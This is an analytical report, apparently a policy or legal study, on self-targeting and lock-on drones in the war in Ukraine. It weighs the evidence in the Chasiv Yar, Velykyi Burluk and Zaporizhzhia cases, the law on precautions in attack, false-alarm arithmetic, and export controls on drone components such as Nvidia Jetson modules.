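Poor video causes errors before the software takes over. Fog, rain, snow and darkness degrade the picture, and the Bumblebee of 2025 had no night camera. Many FPV drones still send low-resolution analogue video. If pilots can't recognise a target from 500 metres but can lock onto one from 2,000, some will attack a shape they have not identified. A better camera or a zoomed image reduces this risk, but a pilot still can't see a driver's clothes from 2,000 metres.

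The last danger arises even when the software works perfectly. After lock-on, a woman may step out of a house beside the parked truck, or a soldier may stop to pick up two children. The software tracks only the truck and does not account for the people around it.

All of these dangers involve a pilot who wanted to hit a military target. Guidance helps a pilot hunting an ambulance as much as one hunting a tank, and the ambulance's jammer no longer protects it once the drone has locked on.

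### Calling off an attack after lock-on

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to call off a strike once it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. Nobody can do this after the link fails. Until then, a pilot can cancel the strike as with any FPV drone if the software accepts an override, although the last few seconds leave little time to react.

One could argue that the pilot has still not broken the law, because nothing becomes apparent to someone looking at a blank screen. Artillery crews are in much the same position, since a shell fired from 20 km away takes about a minute to land and nobody can recall it, and the law permits artillery. The drone pilot has also usually seen the target more recently than a gun crew has.

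The comparison with artillery works much less well for a vehicle than for a bunker. A shell lands near where the crew aimed, so if a truck drives away, the shell hits the road behind it. A guided drone follows the truck, and if the driver pulls up beside a queue at a bus stop, the drone explodes there. After a lock-on at 2,000 metres, the pilot would have to consider every place the truck could reach in the next minute, nearly 900 metres of road in any direction.

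The duty of precaution also covers when and how to attack. A pilot who expects the link to fail should therefore treat the moment before lock-on as the last chance to cancel, and should not lock on where civilians could easily enter the scene. Locking on at 400 metres instead of 2,000 would cut the time without control from 64 seconds to 13. A fibre-optic drone would usually let the pilot watch until impact. Commanders would answer that flying closer before lock-on exposes the drone to the jamming the module was meant to overcome, and that fibre-optic cable is not always available. These objections about feasibility are fair on a battlefield but weaker on a road that buses use.

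A second drone was filming at Borysivka. If a villager had walked up to the warehouse during the dive, the crew might have seen it but been unable to turn the Bumblebee away.

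## Drones that choose their own targets, 2024 to 2026

At Borysivka two men picked the building, although they could not have stopped the drone once its link failed. In four other cases, officials or developers have said that software picked the target. Each of these claims needs proof that no pilot was steering and that the software selected a particular object or person. The absence of a pilot doesn't prove that the software chose the target, because the drone may have been flying to stored coordinates, as Shaheds have done for years.

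The evidence is best for the strike that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Almost certainly, nobody was steering the drone. The evidence that its software was built to select its own target is good but less complete. People had chosen the petrol station it was flying to.

### Ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar

On 10 June 2026 New Scientist published a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. He said at a Ukrainian embassy press event in London that about two years earlier a Ukrainian military unit had sent ten quadcopters to attack whatever they found on one stretch of the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in Donetsk region.

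The drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, and then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which software searched for targets. From that point the unit had no link to them and no video. *No operator and no communication*, published by Головне в Україні, quotes him telling the magazine that "everything that it finds in that particular area will be dead". The unit then sent piloted drones to see what had happened, and he said they found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

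Kokhanovskyy, who was not at the test, is the source for every published account of it. His present company had no part in it, according to *Ukraine’s one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Smith describes him in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* as a professional gamer and wealthy games entrepreneur who moved into drones. He has an interest in making Ukrainian technology sound formidable. But he seems unlikely to have invented the story, because he was describing something Ukraine's own rules forbid, at an event hosted by its embassy.

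The date is also uncertain. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) puts the test around mid-2024 and notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it. But Kokhanovskyy reportedly said it took place during counteroffensive operations. Ukrainian troops were attacking around Bakhmut in summer 2023 and defending Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, so his account fits the earlier date better, though he may have meant a local counterattack. Nobody has named the unit or released any footage.

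If the account is true, the result was poor, with ten drones hitting three targets at most. Because the battlefield was full of other weapons, the crews who flew over afterwards could not be sure that one of the ten had killed the soldiers. Kokhanovskyy said Ukraine never used the method more widely. One academic told New Scientist that the test must have shown the military value of keeping people in control, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Another called it a theft of human dignity. The unit may equally have stopped because Ukraine bans fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack. Officials at the embassy event said the government was discussing with companies how to relax the ban.

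The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) repeats the magazine's headline. Whether this was the first time depends on what happened with the Kargu-2 in Libya in 2020. The Ukrainian claim is a little better supported than the Libyan one, because someone from the side that launched the drones says it happened, whereas Turkish officials denied the claim about the Kargu-2. The Ukrainian claim is plausible but unproven, since it rests on one man's second-hand account.

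Russian soldiers at the front are lawful targets, so the legal objection would be to setting the software to attack everything it finds. On that setting, it does nothing to avoid hitting the wounded, surrendering soldiers or residents who stayed behind. A commander could use it lawfully only with very good reason to think that no such people were in the area, and would have had no way to call the drones back on learning otherwise.

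### The V2U and the market at Velykyi Burluk

Ukrainian military intelligence (HUR) says that Russia's V2U, a small winged drone, can search for and select targets by itself (Long War Journal, *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition*, 2025). Crews launch it from a catapult, and it carries a warhead of about 3 kg. Estimates of its range run from 40 to 80 km. HUR first noticed it at a celebration for tank crews in Kazan in September 2024, and Russian forces first used it in combat in Sumy region in February 2025. By mid-May, Ukrainian radio expert Serhiy Beskrestnov was reporting 30 to 50 a day.

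The V2U became notorious after an attack in May 2025 in Velykyi Burluk, a village in Kharkiv region. Beskrestnov reported that seven of the drones detected vehicles outside a depot of Nova Poshta, a parcel delivery company, and people at a nearby market. They formed a circle, then dived. Bondar adds, in the 2026 CSIS study of Russian drones, that they had left a planned mission to attack. If that is right, no person chose to attack the market, and the crew may have learned of it afterwards or not at all.

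However, a person could have been flying them. HUR found that pilots could also steer the V2U by live video over the mobile phone network. Bondar reports that drones intercepted in June and July 2025 still carried modems, and that only those recovered in October and November had no means of communication. The strongest evidence that the V2U flies without an operator therefore comes from drones built months after the best-known attack on civilians, which took place in May. Bondar combines autonomy and civilian harm in the summary, writing that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat" and kept using it despite civilian casualties. The first claim is well supported for late 2025.

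Beskrestnov evidently inferred the drones' decision from how they flew, since nobody has published a log or any software from the seven. They may have circled because they were coordinating by themselves, because a crew had programmed a meeting point, or because a pilot was guiding one drone and the others followed. Beskrestnov suggested that coloured markings on the wings helped the drones recognise each other, but Bondar treats this as unconfirmed.

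In September 2025 several Ukrainian news sites reported that V2Us with no communication link had attacked groups of people, including at markets. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry with a machine-written summary in a database of AI incidents, lists six such articles. At least three name Beskrestnov in their headlines, and six articles that repeat one expert provide about as much evidence as one. The market is probably the one in Velykyi Burluk. None of these accounts gives the number of people killed or hurt.

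Long War Journal offers two explanations for why the software might have chosen the market. The software may have been unable to tell civilian targets from military ones, or its developers may have programmed it to treat civilian vehicles as targets because soldiers often drive them. The second would be legally more serious, because it would mean that people had decided in advance to attack a class of civilian objects. An investigator might struggle to determine from wreckage alone which explanation was correct. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* explains why software could easily confuse civilian and military vehicles. Armoured vehicles and howitzers are distinctive, but it would be very hard for software to identify a civilian van used by an army without seeing uniformed soldiers climb in.

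In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War thought that drones with machine learning still generally needed some communication with an operator, who had to identify the target. The V2U was consistent with that assessment while it had a modem, but by November it no longer had one.

### Ukraine's tests in Crimea

In late July 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as Ukraine's defence minister, told The New York Times that Ukraine too had tested drones that select their own targets. The tests are taking place in Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026).

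Fedorov would have known whether such tests took place, which makes him a much better source than Kokhanovskyy was for the earlier test. But he gave few details, and it is not publicly known what the drones looked for or what they hit. Meduza writes that nobody has reported any deaths. Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* restates this as tests "with no civilian casualties", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. HRMMU cannot check because it has no access there.

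It is also unclear whether the tests broke Ukraine's ban. Tom's Hardware describes the ban as applying to targeting people, so software that searched only for radars or military vehicles might not breach it. The government may also have relaxed the ban by the time of the tests.

### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

The Molniya is a cheap winged drone, and in its ordinary version a pilot marks the target. In May 2026, Russia began testing self-targeting versions over Zaporizhzhia, a large city in south-eastern Ukraine.

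Ukrainian units first shot down some of the new version in late June, according to sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026), which also promotes the interceptors they used. The units said that the Russians usually launched up to ten at a time, and suspected the 50th Separate Unmanned Systems Brigade, known as "Varyag", of launching them. On 1 July the Ukrainian site BlackSeaNews (2026) reported that a Molniya without any control antenna had struck a target, and that Beskrestnov thought this a bad sign. Two days later Zakharchenko (2026), in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, reported that Russia was using the autonomous version in large numbers. These drones send no signal, so the detectors that drivers carry near the front may not warn of them.

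Russian drones began attacking petrol stations in the city on the morning of 6 July, the news agency UNN (2026) reported at the time. At one station, the emergency services first counted one dead and ten injured, including an 11-year-old. By evening there were two dead and nine injured, and a third person died later. The dead were Tetiana Bubynets, 19, an accounting student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

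In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reconstructed the attack for The New York Times from interviews with Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team. The drone was one of a group of about six. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, it was heading for a petrol station when it failed to clear a block of flats, hit a wall and exploded close to people sheltering below. Bubynets had been running away. Officials said on the day that the drone had hit the station and damaged cars there, so the collision with the wall must have become known later.

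#### What investigators found, and on which drone

News reports often merge evidence from the drone that killed three people with evidence from similar drones found elsewhere in the city.

| Evidence | The fatal drone | Similar Molniyas |
|---|---|---|
| No radio signals | Air defence crews detected none from its group | Units that shot some down called them hard to detect |
| No control antenna | Investigators say so of the drones in general | Found in wreckage before 6 July |
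| Nvidia Jetson Orin computer | Ukrainian officials say it carried one | Journalists photographed two, and Nvidia identified them |
| Terrain images for navigation | Officials say they read them from an unencrypted computer | Officials report the same for drones that did not explode |
| Code naming types of target | Officials say they read it | Officials report the same for drones that did not explode |

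The Jetson Orin is a small computer that the American chip company Nvidia sells for robots and machine vision. It costs a few hundred dollars and reaches Russia through resellers. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the debris of two drones that had failed to explode. Kramer writes that the debris of the fatal attack contained such a computer too, and that officials could read it. But The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, mentions computers only in the wreckage of other drones. Meduza points out that the fatal drone's wreckage does not appear in the newspaper's article.

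A missing antenna is better evidence that a drone had no pilot when the drone is intact. An explosion can destroy an antenna or throw it out of the search area, so finding none in the debris of the fatal drone would prove little by itself. The radio silence of the whole group was recorded in flight, so it does not depend on which parts survived. Together with the evidence from the intact drones, it makes a remote pilot unlikely. It also rules out ordinary last-mile guidance, in which a person has to see the video to mark the target.

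None of this shows whether a drone chooses its own targets or flies to a fixed point. A computer that matches the ground to stored images could be there for navigation only, like the one in a Geran. The distinguishing evidence is the code, which named objects to look for and attack, including propane tanks. Only Ukrainian officials and experts working with them have examined it. Ukraine is a party to the war and has strong reason to publicise Russian misconduct, but the officials and experts also let reporters photograph the hardware, and Nvidia confirmed it despite having no interest in doing so. Publishing the code, or letting an outside laboratory examine it, would settle most of the remaining doubt.

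Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident.

#### What people decided and what software decided

According to the investigators, the attack worked as follows.

1. People chose the petrol station as the destination and loaded images of the route.
2. People trained the software to recognise certain objects, such as propane tanks, and set it to attack them.
3. In flight, the software compared the camera picture with the stored images and steered.
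4. Near the station, the software was to pick one particular object from those it recognised.
5. On the approach, the drone hit the wall.

Software did not choose the station, and neither people nor software chose the three who died. Kramer writes that the drone had selected its exact target, "most likely propane tanks", but a drone that crashed on the way in may have already locked on to a tank or may not have started looking for one. Bondar called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone fitted with such a system, which is accurate in either case. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the weapon as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

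Some later summaries are wrong about this. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), another machine-written entry, says that the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station", but it did neither. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports analysts' concern that such weapons leave machines to decide what is a legitimate target, but at Zaporizhzhia people had made that decision, badly, before the launch.

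No claim has emerged that this petrol station was fuelling army vehicles, so it should count as a civilian object. The choice was not an isolated error. Local air defence officials say that Russia has been aiming its autonomous drones at pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations, and at military recruitment centres, which are at least arguably military objectives. On 9 July another strike on a petrol station in the city killed one person and injured three, the Ukrainian news site DSnews (2026) reported, though it is not established that the drone was of the same kind. It is unclear why the crews chose propane tanks. The tanks may be convenient for testing recognition software because they are large, look much alike and do not move.

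The attack would have been just as unlawful if the same crew had sent a drone without recognition software to the station's coordinates. The software let the crew attack without a pilot, who would have had to watch the forecourt on a screen and could have turned away. Who should answer for that choice is a question for prosecutors.

Three deaths are also a very small part of the civilian toll in Ukraine that month.

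### Fifty military vehicles among a thousand

Nobody has published the error rate of the software in the V2U or the new Molniya. A made-up example shows why even a drone with a good detector could kill many civilians.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 vehicles use a road in a day and 50 of them are military. A drone's software recognises 90 per cent of the military vehicles and mistakes 5 per cent of the civilian ones for military.

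- It flags 0.90 × 50 = 45 military vehicles.
- It flags 0.05 × 950 = 47.5, or about 48, civilian vehicles.
- Of the 93 or so vehicles it flags, about half are civilian.

A manufacturer could truthfully say that this detector correctly identifies 95 per cent of civilian vehicles and 90 per cent of military ones. But because there are 19 times as many civilian vehicles, a drone that dived at a vehicle flagged as military would be as likely as not to hit a civilian one.

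The result depends heavily on who is on the road. With the detector unchanged:

| Military vehicles among 1,000 | Military flagged | Civilian flagged | Civilian share of targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 5% |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 18% |
| 50 | 45 | about 48 | 51% |
| 10 | 9 | about 50 | 85% |

The first row of the table might describe a supply track just behind the trenches, and the last a main road 30 km away. Software that performs well in trials near the front could therefore do terribly when the army moves it to a town, even if its code stays the same. As drones reach farther behind the front, the conditions they operate in become more like those in the lower rows.

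Detecting more of the military vehicles would hardly reduce the civilian share of flagged vehicles, because software that caught all 50 would still flag 48 civilian ones. That share depends mainly on the false alarm rate. To bring it down to one in twenty with 50 military vehicles on the road, the software could wrongly flag only about one civilian vehicle in 400, a twentieth of the rate in the example. With 10 military vehicles, the rate would have to be about one in 2,000.

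Developers can reduce false alarms by making the software flag a vehicle only when it is more certain, but it will then miss more military vehicles. People decide how certain the software must be, and a commander who wants results will be inclined to set that threshold low.

The example understates the risk to civilians by assuming that the drones look at each vehicle only once. A resident who drives the same road ten times, with an independent 5 per cent risk each time, has a 40 per cent chance of being flagged at least once. In practice the errors would not be independent, because the software would tend to make the same mistake about the same van, so the danger would fall mostly on people whose vehicles it mistakes for targets. However, a crew with five drones can attack only five vehicles, no matter how many the software flags.

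A human pilot who mistakes one civilian car in 20 for an army one will also hit mostly civilians on a road where almost everyone is a civilian. But a pilot can take a second look at a car they are unsure about.

### Whether autonomy would spare civilians

Some experts even argue that future weapons should be required to carry artificial intelligence. As Kramer summarises their case, a shell or an unguided bomb cannot detect what it will hit, while a drone with recognition software can at least decide whether to strike, even if not always correctly. Another argument is that human pilots get tired and frightened, and some want revenge. Software that recognised only tanks would not have attacked the man in Antonivka who pulled at his grey hair.

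The Red Cross, however, objects that users cannot predict what a weapon that chooses its own targets will strike, and that no person judges each target in its circumstances. Software trained on thousands of images makes prediction harder, because nobody can fully work out in advance how it will respond to an unfamiliar scene.

The cases test some of these claims and leave others alone.

Only the Zaporizhzhia case has enough detail to compare drones with shells, and the evidence is mixed. A small drone steering for one tank at a petrol station should scatter less than a salvo of artillery fired at the same station. But accuracy protected nobody, because a petrol station with customers was the wrong target, and the drone did not reach it anyway. The comparison also assumes that the crew would otherwise have fired shells. These drones are attractive partly because they need no pilots, who are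 scarce and hunted by the enemy. If the crew would otherwise have left the station alone for lack of a pilot, the software led to an attack that would not have happened without it.

The argument about tired or vengeful pilots has another weakness, which is that the people who decide what the software looks for belong to the same army. A unit that chases buses with piloted drones could train software to recognise buses, and someone on the Russian side trained a drone to attack propane tanks in a city. Software will not break a lawful restriction out of anger, but it also will not refuse an unlawful order, as a pilot might.

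Velykyi Burluk would best support the Red Cross's argument about predictability if seven drones really did abandon their mission for a market, but it is also the case where the role of software is least certain. At Chasiv Yar, the unit reportedly knew the area but had to send other drones to find out what the first ten had done. Zaporizhzhia supports the argument less than the headlines suggest. The destination and the type of target were quite predictable because people had chosen both, and the crash into a wall could have happened to any drone that navigates by camera.

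The objection about judgement is stronger. There is no sign in any of the four cases that the software took account of people near its target. The Ukrainian officials described code that listed objects to attack, and mentioned no check for bystanders. Engineers could presumably add one, so that a drone broke off its attack if it detected people beside the tank. But it would have to detect them in time through a cheap camera, and it still could not weigh their lives against the value of the target.

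The cases do not test the strongest argument for autonomy, which is for software that attacks only tanks and artillery, in open country, for a short time. Calibre Defence considers recognising such targets very achievable, and this software might well kill fewer civilians than artillery would. But both armies in Ukraine now move mostly in civilian vehicles near the front, so software restricted to tanks and artillery would miss many of the targets commanders want to hit. Commanders will be tempted to add vans and pick-up trucks to the list, which would recreate the situation on the road in the worked example.

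Field data could settle part of this dispute, but there is hardly any. Only the armies know how many self-targeting drones they have launched. Evidence may also become harder to get. Investigators in Kherson worked from hundreds of videos that pilots had recorded, but a drone with no link sends nothing back, and Small Wars Journal warns that such weapons may leave neither operator logs nor video. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators were lucky that some drones failed to explode and that their computers were unencrypted. If Russia starts encrypting them, experts will still be able to tell that a drone had no pilot, but probably not what kind of target it was searching for.

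## Controls on drones and their parts since 2022

The Molniya drones that Russia tested over Zaporizhzhia in 2026 carried an American computer, although the United States had effectively banned exports of advanced chips to Russia four years earlier. To limit supply, China also required export licences for more drones and parts, and DJI stopped selling to the Russian and Ukrainian armies.

The supply of drones to both armies kept growing despite the controls. But production totals can't show whether a control made drones more expensive, slower to arrive or lower in quality. Evidence about particular goods is more useful for that.

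### DJI stops selling to Russia and Ukraine

In April 2022 DJI suspended its business in Russia and Ukraine while it reviewed its legal obligations. The company opposes military use of its products, according to Caixin Global's *China adds drone components with military applications to export blacklist* (2024).

The suspension covered only DJI's own sales, so shops in third countries could still sell its quadcopters to volunteers who drove them to the front. In 2023 The New York Times examined Russian customs records and found that more than $12 million of Chinese drones and parts had entered Russia since the invasion, some made by DJI and some by smaller brands. Two years after the suspension, many of the drones used to attack civilians around Kherson were DJI quadcopters. A few may have entered Russia before April 2022, but quadcopters rarely last long at the front, so most had probably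 come through resellers.

### China's export licences

China widened its export controls on drones on 1 September 2023. According to JURIST's *China heightens drone export regulations amid global concerns* (2023), the new rules covered certain engines, payloads, radio equipment and civilian anti-drone systems, and placed some consumer drones under a temporary control meant to last two years. They also banned the export of any unlisted civilian drone for military purposes.

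The temporary control lasted one year. In July 2024 the commerce ministry lifted it, added high-precision motion sensors to the export control list and revised the standards for thermal cameras and target-indicating lasers, as Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry adjusts UAV export controls* (2024) reported.

On paper the ban on military use was the broadest of these rules, but it depends on officials knowing what a buyer intends. In March 2026 an undercover investigation by the research group NORDSINT and The Insider found Chinese companies willing to sell fibre-optic drone equipment to Russian military clients. Telecoms companies use the same type of fibre to connect homes to broadband, so a customs officer would have little reason to stop it. According to NORDSINT's *Gone Fishing* (2026), a parallel system keeps supplying Russia with military hardware despite Western financial sanctions.

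Wreckage also shows Chinese parts reaching Russian factories. According to Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*, Ukrainian military intelligence found that most of the V2U drone's components, including the engine, power supply and satellite-navigation module, came from China despite their Russian labels. Many such parts were probably never on China's control list, so finding them does not prove that anyone broke Chinese law. Ukraine depends on the same suppliers, particularly for the cable in its fibre-optic drones.

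China has recently placed its toughest restrictions on the United States. In December 2024, when reporters asked about curbs on drone exports to America and Europe, a commerce ministry spokesman replied that China controlled all dual-use goods according to law (Global Times, *MOFCOM stresses legitimate regulation on exports of dual-use items including drones*, 2024). In June 2026 the ministry added ten American entities to its export control list, including the drone makers Red Cat and Teal (Thomson Reuters, *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list*, 2026). Since 5 August it has reviewed every shipment of listed drones, key parts and technology to the United States case by case (Xinhua, *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S*, 2026). These measures show that China can target a particular country's drone makers, but it has announced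 nothing similar for Russia.

China's latest rules took effect on 18 November 2026. *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026) describes their new flight-time thresholds, which closely resemble those the United States adopted in August. The table shows how both sets of thresholds, and the older Wassenaar list, apply to civilian drones without advanced sensors.

| Drone | Wassenaar list | United States | China |
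|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone, 20 minutes | No licence | No licence for most countries | No licence |
| DJI Mavic 3, 46 minutes, just below the wind threshold | No licence | No licence for most countries | No licence |
| Sturdier quadcopter, 46 minutes | Licence | No licence for most countries | Certificate for each shipment |
| Wind-resistant survey drone, 2 hours | Licence | No licence for most countries | Certificate for each shipment |
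| Any drone that flies 3 hours or more | Licence | Licence for nearly all countries | Licence |

Chinese exporters get the certificate by filing information before they ship. Chen quotes a Chinese magazine editor who explained that drones once considered sensitive are now common in farming and power-line inspection. Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026) gives national security and non-proliferation as the ministry's official reasons, and reports that a department of China's Central Military Commission issued the rules jointly with the ministry and the customs authority.

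The most important change for FPV drones may be in the rules on parts. Exporters now need permission to ship autopilots specially designed for uncrewed aircraft, and Chen gives no minimum performance for them. An FPV drone's flight controller might count as such an autopilot. If Chinese officials read the rule that way, workshops in both Ukraine and Russia will need suppliers with licences. If they apply it only to complete autopilots for larger aircraft, the rules will hardly affect FPV makers, because the other thresholds are far too high. The engine entry, for example, starts at 16 kilowatts of continuous power. In early December the rules had been in force for less than three weeks, too short a time for any effect to show up in trade data.

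### Sanctions and the shared list of battlefield goods

Western governments banned the sale of many goods to Russia after it invaded Ukraine, but soon found the goods arriving by other routes. In 2023, American and EU officials compared trade records for eight categories of chips and other electronic devices that they considered critical to Russian weapons. They found a surge in sales through Armenia, Kazakhstan and other countries, according to a New York Times report that the Georgian broadcaster Rustavi 2 summarised. The shared list of these goods, which Britain and Japan also use, later grew to 50 customs codes. It helps banks, customs officers and exporters identify transactions that need scrutiny, such as a new trading company suddenly ordering large numbers of processors.

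Since 2024 the European Union has also required its exporters to write a ban on resale to Russia into many contracts for these goods. The clause gives a European seller grounds to sue a distributor that breaks it, but the seller can act only if it learns of the resale.

The New York Times estimated that Russia had nonetheless obtained nearly $4 billion of restricted chips by mid-2024, in an investigation summarised by Euromaidan Press. Many came from Hong Kong, where shell companies bought and re-exported them. Distributors in countries such as Turkey, India and Serbia supplied others, which they bought directly from the manufacturers. American law did not require manufacturers to track their goods once distributors had them.

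Ukrainian military intelligence says it had identified 5,816 foreign components in 202 Russian weapon systems by early August 2026, or about 29 each (TechRadar, *Ukraine claims it found over 5,000 foreign-made components*, 2026). *Ukraine war* (Oshuev and Berdnyk, 2026) reports hundreds of thousands of German parts in Russian drones. The two totals must have been counted differently. Ukrainian intelligence probably listed each kind of component once per weapon, while the German figure probably includes every single part. Neither total shows when the parts reached Russia, and some may have been in warehouses since before the sanctions.

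The sanctions lists also differ from one another. In April 2026 Ukrainian intelligence published a 3D model of a Russian reconnaissance drone worth about $100,000, which contained Chinese and Swiss parts. Only the EU had sanctioned the factory that makes the drone, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just X-rayed Russia’s $100,000 drone* (2026). A bank that checked only the American and British lists could therefore miss a company sanctioned by the EU. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a chapter of its 2026 yearbook, reports that Western embargoes on Russia became less coordinated during 2025 because American policy changed.

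### The Jetson Orin

The Nvidia Jetson Orin is a computer that runs image-recognition software inside a machine, without an internet connection. iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV* gives its price as $249, though more powerful versions cost more. Students use it to learn programming, and engineers put it in robots and in cameras that inspect goods on a production line. Software that detects a cracked bottle on a conveyor belt has much in common with software that detects a truck on a road, and both need this kind of computer.

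Ukrainian officials have reported the module in at least four Russian weapons:

- the V2U;
- the MS001, a version of the Shahed with a thermal camera, which a Ukrainian military official described in 2025 as able to identify targets on its own;
- the S-71M, a cruise missile;
- the self-targeting version of the Molniya.

The evidence is strongest for the Molniya, because Nvidia itself identified the module. According to TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin*, no independent laboratory has publicly confirmed the chip, but the main thing a laboratory could add is a serial number, which might lead to the shop that sold the module.

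Nvidia told Kramer that it does not sell the module in Russia but that resellers offer it widely. According to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*, the company promised to cut off any distributor it found violating American export controls. That promise doesn't commit Nvidia to looking for such distributors, and it does nothing to stop people from buying the module second-hand.

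The S-71M missile is the clearest proof that Nvidia Jetson modules reached Russia after the sanctions began. Nvidia closed its Russian offices and stopped direct sales in 2022, and the version of the module in the missile came out a year later, according to OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile*, so it cannot have been stock left over from before the sanctions. Nvidia pointed out that many resellers offer used Jetsons.

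Smugglers relabel Nvidia hardware as consumer gadgets and send it in small parcels through shell companies in Hong Kong, mainland China, Singapore and Turkey, according to TechSpot's *Russia field-testing new AI drone powered by Nvidia's Jetson Orin supercomputer*. American investigators estimated that about $17 million of Nvidia products entered Russia this way in 2023. Nobody seems to have published the full route of any module found in a drone.

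At the highest rate that Serhiy Beskrestnov reported for the V2U, 50 a day, Russia would use 1,500 modules a month. At $249 each, they would cost about $370,000 a month, or $4.5 million a year. The estimated $17 million of Nvidia hardware smuggled into Russia in 2023 would have covered a year's supply almost four times over, though much of it was presumably other hardware.

### What might have kept the module out of Russian drones

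A stricter ban on sales to Russia would have changed nothing, because Nvidia had already stopped selling there. Controls on the sale in Hong Kong or Istanbul might have helped.

The most drastic option is to require a licence for every export of the module. Officials would then know the name of each foreign buyer, but a student in Nairobi would wait weeks for a $249 computer, and smugglers could still apply through a company with a respectable address. Smugglers could also buy the modules in the United States, where customers would not need export licences, and post them abroad.

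Requiring Nvidia and its distributors to track sales would burden ordinary buyers much less. Distributors would record serial numbers, check the identity of anyone ordering in bulk and report suspicious patterns. Someone buying one module for a school robot would hardly notice. Smugglers could split their orders, as one of Islamic State's buyers did, but the records would still help after an attack. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could have traced the modules in the intact Molniyas by serial number, as Conflict Armament Research did with Islamic State's quadcopters, at least as far as the last recorded sale. Officials could then have sanctioned the seller.

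Nvidia could also require each module to register online before its first use and refuse to activate modules in Russia. This would inconvenience factories that keep their machines offline. A skilled Russian team could probably activate modules in another country or bypass the check.

Any of these measures might raise the price, which matters for a drone as cheap as the Molniya. The ordinary version originally cost about $300, so a $249 module nearly doubles the cost. If smugglers charged three times the list price for the module, the drone would cost about $1,050, still about a fiftieth of the price of a Lancet. The Molniya's makers could also turn to similar modules from other companies, including Chinese ones. Tracking duties would probably have slowed Russia's tests and exposed some sellers, but they would not have prevented the strike of 6 July, because Russia needed only a handful of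 drones for it.

### Looser American rules for drones

While Western governments were trying to keep parts from Russia, the United States was making its own drones easier to export. It had started with the largest in 2017, when American officials began asking the other MTCR members to relax the strong presumption against exporting Category I drones. A 2018 proposal would have moved some drones below a certain speed into Category II. The United States adjusted it several times to meet objections, then acted alone in July 2020, according to Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025).

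Since then Washington has treated selected Category I drones with a top speed below 800 km/h as if they were in Category II. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* lists the Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk among the drones the change concerned. President Biden's administration kept the policy. In September 2025 the State Department went further, announcing that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft.

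The American argument is mainly commercial. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, cites an unnamed official who told Reuters that the policy would make the United States the leading supplier instead of "ceding that space to Turkey and China". The policy could also allow the sale of more than 100 MQ-9 drones to Saudi Arabia. The State Department added that export controls had to keep up with how armies now fight.

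Supporters of the old rules worry less about the Reaper than about looser rules for other weapons. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that relaxing the rules for slow drones could make it easier to justify relaxing them for conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* makes the kind of case he warned about, arguing that the targeted spread of American missiles as well as drones would help solve current security problems. The studies that the Congressional Research Service cites express less alarm about drones themselves, and RAND reports from 2014 and 2018 played down the risk that buyers would convert them into cruise missiles.

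Most of this debate concerns weapons of mass destruction, but the strikes in Burkina Faso and Sudan killed civilians with large drones carrying conventional munitions. Buyers who cannot get an American drone can already get a Turkish or Chinese one, so a refusal from Washington might not save anyone. An American sale at least bars the buyer from passing the drone on without permission, and American officials check how the buyer uses it. It is less clear whether they would stop supplies after a strike on a market.

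A January 2026 rule extended the loosening to smaller aircraft. It let American companies export drones with a flight time of less than an hour to most Wassenaar members without a licence. It also let close partners receive some drones with ranges above 300 km under a general exception, provided the drones could not carry 500 kg that far. The department estimated in the Federal Register that the rule would save 30 licence applications a year, which suggests the old rules had affected little trade.

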